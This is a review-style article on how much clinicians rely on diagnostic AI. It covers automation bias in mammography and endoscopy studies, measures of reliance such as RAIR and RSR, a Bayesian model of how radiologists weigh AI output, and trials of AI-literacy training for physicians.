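# Interventions to calibrate clinicians' reliance on diagnostic AI

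## Why clinicians can trust diagnostic AI too little and too much

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a patient's images, test results or history and returns a finding or a diagnosis for a clinician to consider. Image classifiers work on scans, tissue slides and endoscopy video. Some only mark a suspicious spot for the clinician to identify, while others attach a score or a label such as "benign". With language models, a physician types in the history, examination findings and laboratory results, and the model suggests diagnoses. The clinician normally makes the final decision, so how much a patient gains from an accurate model depends on the clinician's reliance on it, meaning how far the decision follows the model's advice. Trust is the attitude behind reliance, but a doctor who trusts a tool may still overrule it.

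How much clinicians should rely on diagnostic AI depends on the tool. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a trial of AI that marks polyps in 12 English hospitals. The AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 48.4% to 56.6%. Identifying a polyp's type is harder than marking it, and in another study they review, experienced endoscopists identified the type correctly 75.2% of the time and the AI 71.6%.

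Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a diagnostic tool calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls negative. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* gives both for radiologists and for an AI working alone. Sensitivity was 69.9% for the radiologists and 67.1% for the AI, a difference that chance could explain. Specificity was 77.6% for the radiologists and 93.0% for the AI. Because cancer is rare in screening, most of the AI's flags would still be false. On the paper's figures, 10,000 women would include about 16 with cancer. The AI would flag 11 of them and miss about five, and it would also flag some 700 healthy women. Its positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct, is therefore only 1.5%. A radiologist working beside it would see hundreds of false flags and hardly ever a miss, so day-to-day experience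 gives little basis for knowing when to believe it.

Most of the evidence on what clinicians do with AI advice comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of past cases with known answers. Typically the same clinicians read the cases with and without AI, weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found 67 that compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI; 36 of those also reported how the AI did alone. The AI-alone results matter most here because, without them, a study can show that AI helped clinicians but not how much of its help they turned down.

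### Rejecting correct advice

Under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice. For example, a radiologist under-relies when an AI marks a tumour on a chest scan and the radiologist dismisses it as a blood vessel.

An early chatbot trial shows this pattern and how hard it is to interpret. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference works, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored their overall reasoning, which covered the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final answer and the next tests. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored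 92%.

The trial cannot show whether the physicians saw the right answer and rejected it. The researchers had refined their prompt for the model-alone runs, whereas the physicians wrote their own prompts, so some of them may never have received the better answer. Goh and colleagues suggest prompting as an explanation.

The trial also dates from late 2023, and physicians have since gained more from purpose-built systems. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, a customised GPT presented its assessment alongside the clinician's and commented on where they differed. Accuracy was 85% in one version and 82% in the other, against 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone reached 90%, which was not significantly better than the teams. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that, after statistical adjustment, the rate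 at which physicians' top three diagnoses included the right one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%.

Still, studies of tools other than chatbots have also found a shortfall against the AI alone. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI by itself. Strong and colleagues summarise the review a little more favourably. They say that AI can improve on clinicians' unaided performance, but that teams rarely outperform both the clinician and the AI alone, and that results vary with the clinician's expertise and how the two divide the work.

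Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same split across 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, many of them outside medicine. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the human or the AI alone. The combination beat both when humans outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI when the AI outperformed humans. A team that sees the AI's answer on every case and still scores below it must have rejected some correct answers.

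Vaccaro and colleagues conjecture that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at deciding when to believe it. They cite experiments that all used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by always following it. If the conjecture applies to medicine, the clinicians who could gain most from an accurate model would be the least able to judge its advice.

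### Accepting wrong advice

Over-reliance, the opposite error, means accepting AI advice that is wrong. It often comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, which researchers first described in aviation. The absence of an alert also counts as advice. If a mammography system leaves a cancer unmarked and a radiologist therefore passes the image as normal, the radiologist has over-relied on the system.

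In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. A human reader is useful in these cases because the readers could find most of these cancers by themselves.

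*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers, who attribute the misses to reduced search. The eye-tracking data only partly support this explanation. Readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a small drop compared with the loss of 32 percentage points. Some readers may have looked directly at a lesion but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

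False marks did not harm these readers' specificity, which rose from 21% to 39% on the wrongly marked cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly recommended recall when unaided, and two did so with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

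Less experienced readers may be more easily misled by an AI's false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

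Experience gives less protection than that result implies. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

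These figures can't be used to estimate how much harm AI does in a screening clinic, because the AI in Taib and colleagues' study was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than any tool a hospital would keep, and the readers had little previous exposure to AI support. The breast radiologist Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after the study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026, the journal published another in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. Both findings can be true, because a tool can help readers find more cancers overall and still cause them to miss some they would have caught without it.

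### Both errors in one group of endoscopists

In Barrett's oesophagus, the lining of the lower gullet changes in a way that can lead to cancer. Endoscopists look for early cancerous change, which is easy to miss. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos with and without AI. They sorted 1,034 decisions by whether the endoscopist's first answer was right, whether the AI was right, and what the endoscopist finally decided.

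| First answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 629 | 11 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 | 154 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 | 79 |

The endoscopists disregarded correct advice and finished with a wrong answer in 165 decisions, or 16% of the total. In nearly all of these they had started out wrong and stayed there. Over-reliance was rarer in absolute terms, with 20 correct answers given up for the AI's wrong one, but it also had fewer chances to occur. (The paper's abstract says that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. Its tables show something else: the 9% is 11 of the 122 changes of mind, and in those 11 the AI was right. Of 710 correct first answers, the endoscopists abandoned 31, about 4%.)

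The four experts were more sceptical of the AI's advice than the other 18 endoscopists, but this did not protect them from wrong advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was correct, the experts switched in 16 of 57 decisions (28%) and the others in 70 of 183 (38%). When their first answer was correct and the AI was wrong, the two groups switched at about the same rate, in 5 of 18 decisions (28%) and 15 of 52 (29%). These numbers are small, especially for the experts. In a survey the participants had rated the AI as fairly trustworthy, and in interviews they often could not explain why they had overruled it beyond saying that it "did not feel right".

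If the endoscopists had always followed the AI, 85% of their answers would have been correct instead of 74%. Roser and colleagues estimate that such "blind trust" would have produced around 16% more correct cases, but this leaves out the 55 decisions in which the endoscopists disagreed with the AI and were right. The net gain is about 11 percentage points, which is still large. In an August 2026 essay reported by Medical Economics, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue more generally that once an AI is consistently better than physicians, adding a physician to correct it tends to make the results worse. Two of the four have business interests in medical AI, but that doesn't determine whether their argument is sound.

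The word "consistently" weakens this argument, because all 96 videos came from one German hospital and more than half showed cancerous change. Pesapane notes that the same model gives different results in a different population, and that its accuracy can decline without any visible sign. A clinician who has stopped checking the model's output would not notice the decline.

### What a general push in either direction does

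The aim is therefore calibrated reliance, which means following AI advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise defines appropriate reliance by whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Telling clinicians in general terms to trust AI more, or to be wary of it, does not give them that ability.

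In the Barrett's data, endoscopists switched to the AI's answer in 36% of the decisions where it would have corrected them (86 of 240) and in 29% of those where it would have misled them (20 of 70). These rates are close, so the endoscopists distinguished only slightly between correct and incorrect advice. Formal measures of reliance start from the same two rows of the table. If an enthusiastic lecture made the endoscopists ten percentage points more likely to switch in both situations, they would correct 24 more mistakes and spoil 7 more correct answers. A warning about AI errors that reduced switching by the same amount would save 7 correct answers but leave 24 more mistakes uncorrected.

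The lecture seems to help overall here, but only because this AI was right in most of the disagreements. If the AI had been wrong in most of them, the same lecture would have done net harm. The errors also aren't equally serious, since a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

Experiments outside medicine have found this trade-off too. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a language model's advice: a standing disclaimer, highlighting of the most uncertain words, and wording that implied the answer without stating it. The 400 participants solved logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. All three changes reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, according to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Some participants grew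 more confident after relying on the advice inappropriately. The participants were not clinicians, and may have lacked the kind of knowledge that a specialist can use to check advice.

A more selective remedy needs some signal of when the AI's advice is good. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the user's level of trust as the cue, showing explanations that support the AI's answer when trust is low and explanations against it when trust is high. The Barrett's trial suggests a cue in the AI's output, since a steady mark on the video accompanied 82% of the changes that corrected a mistake but only 37.5% of those that introduced one.

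### Four points at which to intervene

Hospitals and researchers can use four main kinds of intervention, each at a different point in the clinician's work. Training comes first, before the clinician uses the tool on patients. Roser and colleagues, for instance, propose that clinicians learn what the output means, go through annotated examples of typical failures, and practise on simulated cases with immediate feedback.

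Disclosing the model's accuracy lets clinicians consider it while they are weighing a piece of advice. A label or line beside the output gives the sensitivity, specificity or predictive value, which they can compare with their own confidence.

Performance feedback comes after the decision and shows clinicians how their answers and the model's compared with the true answer, which helps them judge which to rely on in the next case. Pesapane recommends that radiologists keep their own log, writing one line each time they overrule the model or defer to it over their own judgment. After a year, they have a record of where the tool fails in their department.

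The fourth kind of intervention changes the order of work on a case. In commitment-first reading, the clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and may then revise it, whereas in AI-first reading the clinician sees the answer before recording anything. Commitment-first reading is well suited to preventing the failure that Taib and colleagues observed, because radiologists who have already searched the whole image cannot have stopped early when the AI left an area unmarked. It is less suited to preventing the most common error in the Barrett's study, where endoscopists kept their own wrong diagnosis in 154 decisions even though they could see the correct answer.

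## How reliance is measured and what correct weighting would look like

Measuring reliance on a case requires the clinician's first answer, the AI's advice and the clinician's final answer. The main measures use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. The simplest is the deference rate, the share of these cases in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls it the "switch fraction". In the Barrett's trial, only the endoscopist or only the AI was right in 310 decisions. The endoscopists switched in 106 of them, a deference rate of 34%.

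A deference rate doesn't show whether the switches were good ones. The endoscopists would have had the same rate if they had switched 106 times when the AI was right and never when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two separate rates in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates their definitions case by case:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): among cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the clinician switches.
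- Relative self-reliance (RSR): among cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the clinician does not switch.

The endoscopists had a RAIR of 36% and an RSR of 71%. The sum of the two rates is more useful than either alone, because a clinician who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and one who always ignores it has an RSR of 100%. Clinicians who cannot tell good advice from bad switch equally often whether the advice is good or bad, so their rates add up to 100%. The endoscopists' rates add up to 107%.

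Many studies report cruder measures. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 16 gave the accuracy of the final decisions, but only ten gave RAIR and nine gave RSR. Eight gave the share of final answers that matched the AI's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that such agreement does not distinguish people who followed the AI from people who had already reached the same answer. In the Barrett's trial, the endoscopist's first answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong in 724 of 1,034 decisions, so agreement would have been about 70% even if no endoscopist had seen the AI's advice.

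Counts of over-reliance also depend on how it is defined. Some researchers count every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, even if the clinician had already reached that answer alone. The Barrett's trial contains 99 over-reliant decisions by that definition and 20 by the definition behind RSR, which counts only correct answers that the clinician gave up.

### When there is no first answer

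Nobody can calculate these rates directly in AI-first reading. Suppose a radiologist opens a scan, sees the AI's mark on a tumour and reports the tumour. The case belongs in the RAIR calculation only if the advice changed the radiologist's answer, but the record doesn't show whether the radiologist would have found the tumour unaided. This is why 20 of the 22 experiments in the review asked for an answer before showing the advice.

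In reader studies where each clinician also reads the cases without AI, that reading can serve as the first answer. But people do not always give the same answer twice, so some apparent switches are only inconsistency. Even in the Barrett's data, endoscopists changed between right and wrong in 16 of the 724 decisions where the AI gave them no reason to change. If one group of clinicians works with AI and another without it, the study can show only a net effect. On cases where the AI is wrong, for example, the gap in accuracy between the groups is the number of answers the AI made wrong minus any that clinicians happened to correct.

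Asking for a first answer may itself change how clinicians treat advice, which researchers have examined in experiments on reading order.

Reliance on chatbots is also hard to measure because a diagnosis may take shape over several exchanges. A physician may describe a patient, ask about one suspicion, then add a laboratory result and ask again. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the person's contribution then can't be cleanly separated from the model's. A chatbot's response may also support two diagnoses at once, or name the right disease but recommend the wrong test. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how the user's answer changes from one exchange to the next. Trials that compare only overall scores, like that of Goh and colleagues, give neither RAIR nor RSR.

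### A worked example

Take a yes/no diagnosis that a clinician alone gets right in 70% of cases and an AI in 80%. Assume that their errors are independent, meaning that the cases the clinician gets wrong are no harder than average for the AI. Both are then right in 56% of cases (0.70 × 0.80), only the AI is right in 24%, only the clinician is right in 14%, and both are wrong in the remaining 6%. With two possible answers, being wrong together means agreeing, so nothing prompts the clinician to reconsider. If clinicians change their answer only when the AI disagrees, then:

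Final accuracy = 0.56 + 0.24 × RAIR + 0.14 × RSR

| Clinician's behaviour | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Switches in half of all disagreements, whoever is right | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Switches at the Barrett's endoscopists' rates | 36% | 71% | 75% |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Takes most correct advice and resists half of the wrong advice | 90% | 50% | 85% |
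| Settles every disagreement correctly | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Clinicians who switch to the AI's answer at a constant rate *d*, whether or not the AI is right, have a RAIR of *d* and an RSR of 1 − *d*, so the formula reduces to 0.70 + 0.10*d*. Their accuracy rises steadily as they defer more, up to the AI's own 80% when they always defer. In general, their final accuracy is their unaided accuracy plus *d* times the difference between the AI's accuracy and theirs, which is negative when the AI is less accurate.

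A clinician who follows the AI most of the time needs only a slight ability to tell its right advice from its wrong advice to outperform it. With a RAIR of 90%, the clinician and AI together do better than the AI alone once RSR exceeds about 17%. With a RAIR of 70%, RSR has to exceed 51%. Below a RAIR of about 42%, the clinician cannot outperform the AI even by resisting all of its wrong advice, because too many of the clinician's own mistakes remain uncorrected.

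Assuming independent errors usually overstates how well the team would perform, because difficult cases tend to be difficult for everyone. If the clinician and the AI were both wrong in 15% of cases instead of 6%, with the same individual accuracies, the best possible team would reach 85% accuracy, and a clinician with a RAIR of 90% would need an RSR above 30% to beat the AI. In the Barrett's data, the endoscopist and the AI were both wrong in 84 decisions, compared with about 48 expected if their errors were independent.

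The formula also gives every error equal weight, so a hospital that cares more about missed disease than false alarms would have to calculate RAIR and RSR separately for diseased and healthy patients.

### How much weight the AI's reading deserves

Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no, and clinicians have degrees of suspicion too. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines how radiologists combine a tool's probability with their own judgment. In the August 2026 version, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past Stanford patients. They read some with the patient's clinical history and some without, and some with the output of CheXpert, an academic image classifier from 2019. For each possible finding, they gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.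 The main analysis covers two findings, airspace opacity (a whitened area of lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

The AI matched that panel better than 78% of the radiologists did. Radiologists who saw its output moved their estimates about 18% of the way towards it, but on average became no more accurate. The AI helped when it gave a finding a very low probability, but made their estimates worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

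The AI's measured performance depends on which panel sets the standard. When the standard was the consensus of the other participants, who were given the clinical history, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists. The researchers report that showing its output had much the same effects under that standard.

To explain the results, they fitted a model of how a radiologist updates a belief. For one radiologist and one case, it is:

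log [p(ω=1 | sᴬ, sᴴ) / p(ω=0 | sᴬ, sᴴ)] = b · log [π(sᴬ | ω=1, s̃) / π(sᴬ | ω=0, s̃)] + d · log [π(ω=1 | sᴴ) / π(ω=0 | sᴴ)]

ω is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, sᴬ is the AI's output, and sᴴ is all the other information the radiologist has. The radiologist's beliefs are written p, and the true probabilities π. The left side is the log odds that the radiologist gives after seeing the AI's output. On the right, the term after b measures how much more common this output is in patients with the finding than in those without it, and the term after d is the odds based on the radiologist's own information. The radiologist gives these two terms the weights b and d (this d is unrelated to the switching rate in the worked example). s̃ is the part of their own information that radiologists take into account when they judge what the AI's output adds.

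With b = d = 1 and s̃ = sᴴ, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence. Correct weighting therefore means weighting the AI's output by how much it adds to what the radiologist already knows, rather than averaging the two opinions. The amount it adds can range from almost nothing to a lot, depending on the case.

#### Giving the AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d. The radiologists' choices implied that they considered a missed finding about twice as bad as a false alarm, so follow-up was worthwhile once the probability passed one third. Suppose a radiologist puts a finding at 20%, and among patients who look the same to the radiologist, the AI's output is four times as common in those with the finding as in those without it. Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 50%, which is high enough to justify follow-up.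 A radiologist with b = 0.26 and d = 1 raises it only to 26% and does not recommend follow-up.

This patient loses the benefit of the AI but is no worse off than if the radiologist had never seen its output. A radiologist who only underweights the AI adjusts in the right direction and never too far, so whenever the AI changes the decision, Bayes' rule would have changed it too. The researchers prove that, with d = 1, AI assistance cannot make such a radiologist's decisions worse in expectation, though it may still harm an individual patient. There is no such guarantee for a radiologist who overweights the AI, because they can adjust too far and act when the evidence does not justify it.

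#### Treating the AI as an independent opinion

Because the radiologist and the AI assess the same X-ray, a shadow that makes the radiologist suspicious will often raise the AI's score too. A radiologist who treats that score as independent evidence counts the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, which corresponds to an empty s̃ in the formula.

The mistake can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, the radiologist puts this patient's probability at 32%, and the AI estimates 24%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence for the finding because it is above the 15% base rate. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence and gives it a weight of 0.26 goes up from 32% to 35%, just past the threshold for follow-up. But perhaps the AI usually gives images this suspicious a higher score when the finding is present.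 In that case 24% is mildly reassuring, the correct estimate is below 32%, and the AI's estimate has led the radiologist to recommend an unnecessary follow-up.

More trust in the AI would make this worse. At full weight (b = 1), the same radiologist would go up to 46%. The researchers prove that a radiologist who makes this mistake can be worse off with AI at any positive weights. Persuading radiologists to trust AI more would therefore recover some of what they lose by underweighting it, but would enlarge their errors wherever they misread what its output adds. Radiologists would also have to learn to judge whether the AI's score is higher or lower than they would expect for a similar image.

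#### What the radiologists did

The estimates come from two of the experiment's three designs, in which 68 radiologists read the same cases with and without AI. In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists made both mistakes, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. Versions without the second mistake predicted that AI would help at every level of its output, so they could not reproduce the harm in the middle of the range.

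In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction. AI assistance raised the average error in those readings by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22, whereas correct updating would have lowered it by 0.085. In another 25.1%, treating the AI as independent pointed the radiologist in the right direction without overstating the evidence. AI assistance lowered the error in these readings by 0.095, less than half the 0.208 reduction that correct updating would have achieved. In the remaining readings, treating the AI as independent pointed the radiologist in the right direction but overstated the evidence, and AI assistance slightly raised the error.

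The participants had seen the tool's accuracy figures and 50 example cases with its output before they started, so unfamiliarity with it is not an obvious explanation. They also differed considerably, and 48% of them improved with AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up work in which a realistic view of one's own accuracy reliably predicted who would gain, while experience and unaided accuracy did not.

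The model warrants some caution because the researchers had not registered the model comparison in advance and inferred what each radiologist knew from the probabilities that the radiologist reported. The finding that AI made some readings worse comes directly from the experiment and does not depend on the model. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

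### Reliance among clinicians who answered first

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) pooled six of their own studies in *Calibrating Reliance*, with more than 300 medical professionals in all. Every study used commitment-first reading, so the researchers could observe each switch directly. The tasks were knee MRI, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy. The AI's accuracy was 78% or 80% in the five studies for which they give it.

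Clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements. The rate ranged from 13% on the knee scans to 44% on the spinal X-rays, so the average is a poor guide to any one specialty. Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Clinicians whose first answer was wrong kept it more often than not when the AI was correct, and those whose first answer was right seldom switched when the AI was wrong.

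The size of these tendencies is uncertain because some of the paper's figures conflict. The log-odds ratio for keeping a wrong answer is 0.56 in the text of the results and 0.70 in the table. For accepting wrong advice, it is −1.83 in the text and −1.50 in the table. The average gain in accuracy is two percentage points in the abstract and 3.5 in the results. The direction of each effect is the same in both places. By a rough conversion, either set of log-odds implies a RAIR of a little over a third and an RSR of 80% or more.

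The researchers also report an "appropriate reliance" score of 28%, which they class as poor. The score is the share of all cases that count as appropriate reliance. A case counts if the clinician ends up right after disagreeing with the AI or after both were wrong, or if the clinician shares the AI's error but becomes less confident in it. If both were right from the start, the case counts only if the clinician becomes more confident, which is impossible for a clinician who was already certain. Correct diagnoses can therefore lower the score, and 28% does not mean that clinicians handled the other 72% of cases badly. In the worked example, a clinician who settled every disagreement correctly would be right in 94% of cases but, with no changes in confidence, would score only 38%, which the researchers class as "fair".

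The accuracy results are more encouraging. In the spinal X-ray study and one endoscopy study, clinicians improved after seeing the AI's advice, even though the AI was less accurate than the average clinician. Switching to its answers indiscriminately would have made them less accurate, so they must have had some ability to pick out the good advice, unless they improved because they took a second look at the case. The spinal study included only seven specialists and 12 images.

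Combined scores can also rise without any improvement in judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised an appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them. If an AI is right more often than not, following it more often, whether or not it is correct, will raise such a score.

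#### Citations as a reason to switch

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports RAIR and RSR separately. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. After each answer, they saw the choice of a language model that searches guidelines and textbooks, along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

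RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%. The physicians switched to the model's answer in 64% of the cases where they were initially wrong and it was right, and in 35% of those where they were initially right and it was wrong. This gap was much wider than among the Barrett's endoscopists. The physicians still did worse than the model, which answered 87.5% of the same questions correctly, based on the paper's counts. Most of the shortfall came from under-reliance, since they left 61 errors uncorrected despite correct advice and gave up 17 correct answers for wrong advice. At the same RAIR, even an RSR of 100% would have raised their accuracy to only about 85%.

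The citations were closely tied to both kinds of decision:

| Physician's view of the citations | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supports it | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians who found a citation convincing switched to the model's answer in 77% of cases when it was right and 65% when it was wrong, so they were close to deferring at a constant rate. A convincing citation was a fair reason to lean towards the model, which was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most of the physicians saw support for its answer, compared with 65.8% on the others. But physicians who found a citation convincing did little further checking that separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

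The study does not establish that citations caused the switching. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, and those already persuaded by it may have read the passages more generously. No comparison group saw the answer without citations, and the RSR figures rest on only 48 decisions. The design also cannot separate the model's help from the benefit of thinking about a question twice. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations independently. They also suggest that such tools indicate whether a cited passage establishes the answer or only concerns the same disease or drug.

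## Training clinicians to use diagnostic AI

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most X-rays should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, unless training can correct the way radiologists weigh the AI's output. Whether training can do this depends partly on what it teaches. A lecture on language models, a set of example scans with a tool's scores, and practice on cases that the tool gets wrong each teach clinicians something different.

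General AI literacy covers what AI systems can do, how to prompt a chatbot and how to check its answers. It should reduce under-reliance caused by unfamiliarity or poor prompting, since physicians who describe the patient well are more likely to get a correct answer. It should also reduce over-reliance by encouraging physicians to check answers more often. But physicians who know that chatbots make mistakes still don't know whether a particular answer is wrong.

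Familiarisation teaches clinicians what a particular tool's output means, usually through example cases. A radiologist might learn whether a suspicion score of 35 out of 100 is common or rare in healthy patients. Familiarisation should mainly reduce under-reliance, since clinicians have little reason to change their minds because of a number they can't interpret. It may increase over-reliance if the examples make the tool look more accurate than it is.

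In one form of training, clinicians diagnose practice cases in which some of the AI tool's advice is wrong, and then learn the correct diagnoses. The aim is to reduce over-reliance by showing them which kinds of cases the tool handles badly. If they learn only that the tool can fail, they may become more sceptical of all its advice and reject more correct advice.

A study of training therefore needs to measure both errors, ideally as RAIR and RSR.

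### Twenty hours of AI literacy in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran two randomised trials with Pakistani physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, appeared in *Nature Health* in February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 60 physicians to use conventional resources alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Under the scoring scheme in the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), physicians receive points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

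Among the 58 physicians who finished, those who used GPT-4o scored an average of 71.4%, and those who did not scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 82.9%, according to AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas*.

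These physicians gained much more from a chatbot than the untrained US physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial, whose median score was only two points higher with GPT-4. Training may not explain the difference, because the US physicians scored 74% without a chatbot, which left them far less room to improve, and they used an earlier model.

A comparison within the Pakistani trial can't settle the question either. The trial measured what GPT-4o added for physicians who had all taken the course, so there was no untrained group using GPT-4o to compare them with. LUMS, Qazi's university, nevertheless presents the study as evidence that access to AI is not enough and that training in critical evaluation is essential. That may be true, but untrained physicians might have gained just as much from GPT-4o.

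AcademicJobs reports that the gains were largest among physicians with less than 8.5 years' experience and those who seldom used language models, and takes this as a sign that training is valuable. The course may have made up for inexperience with chatbots. Less experienced physicians may also have gained more because they scored lower without help.

One result hints that the physicians used their own judgment. According to LUMS, they outscored GPT-4o in 31% of cases, and Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. However, scores vary between answers, so physicians who did worse than GPT-4o on average would still sometimes beat it by chance. The 31% figure also doesn't measure how often they rejected a correct suggestion in the remaining cases.

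### When trained physicians received wrong advice

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when the AI's advice is wrong. Each of the 44 physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult or ignore a GPT-4o recommendation for each one. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Because the recommendations were already written, skill in writing prompts mattered less here than the ability to evaluate an answer.

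The physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained the planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

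*Augmentation or erosion?* cites the trial as evidence that wrong advice can mislead even physicians trained in AI literacy. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu doubt that the result shows automation bias.

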